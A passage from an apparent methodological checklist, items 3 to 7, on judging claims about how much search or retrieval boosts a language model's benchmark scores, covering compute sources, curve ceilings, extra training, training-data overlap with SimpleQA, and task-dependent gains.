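3. Where do the compute figures come from? Developers' own figures are best, and estimates from hardware are usable if they come with a range. Figures inferred from benchmark scores, like those behind the ratio of 1.7, should not set the slope of a benchmark curve.

4. What does another reasonable curve give? If someone reports only the 135, ask for the logistic figure and for the ceiling it assumes. Moving that ceiling by three points changed the answer by more than the sampling error did.

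5. What else came with the enhancement? OpenAI's *GPT-4o Mini Search Preview* describes a "specialized model" that OpenAI trained to carry out web searches. The 88% therefore measures search and extra training together, and the ordinary mini model with a search tool might do worse.

6. Could a plain model have learned the answers from the text available? For SimpleQA, one would want to know how many of the cited pages were in OpenAI's training data. Only OpenAI can check.

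7. Does the multiplier apply to the task at hand? In the experiments by Fang and colleagues, retrieval took Llama 3.1 8B from 1.5% to 74.0% on SimpleQA, but only from 30.6% to 34.8% on GPQA.
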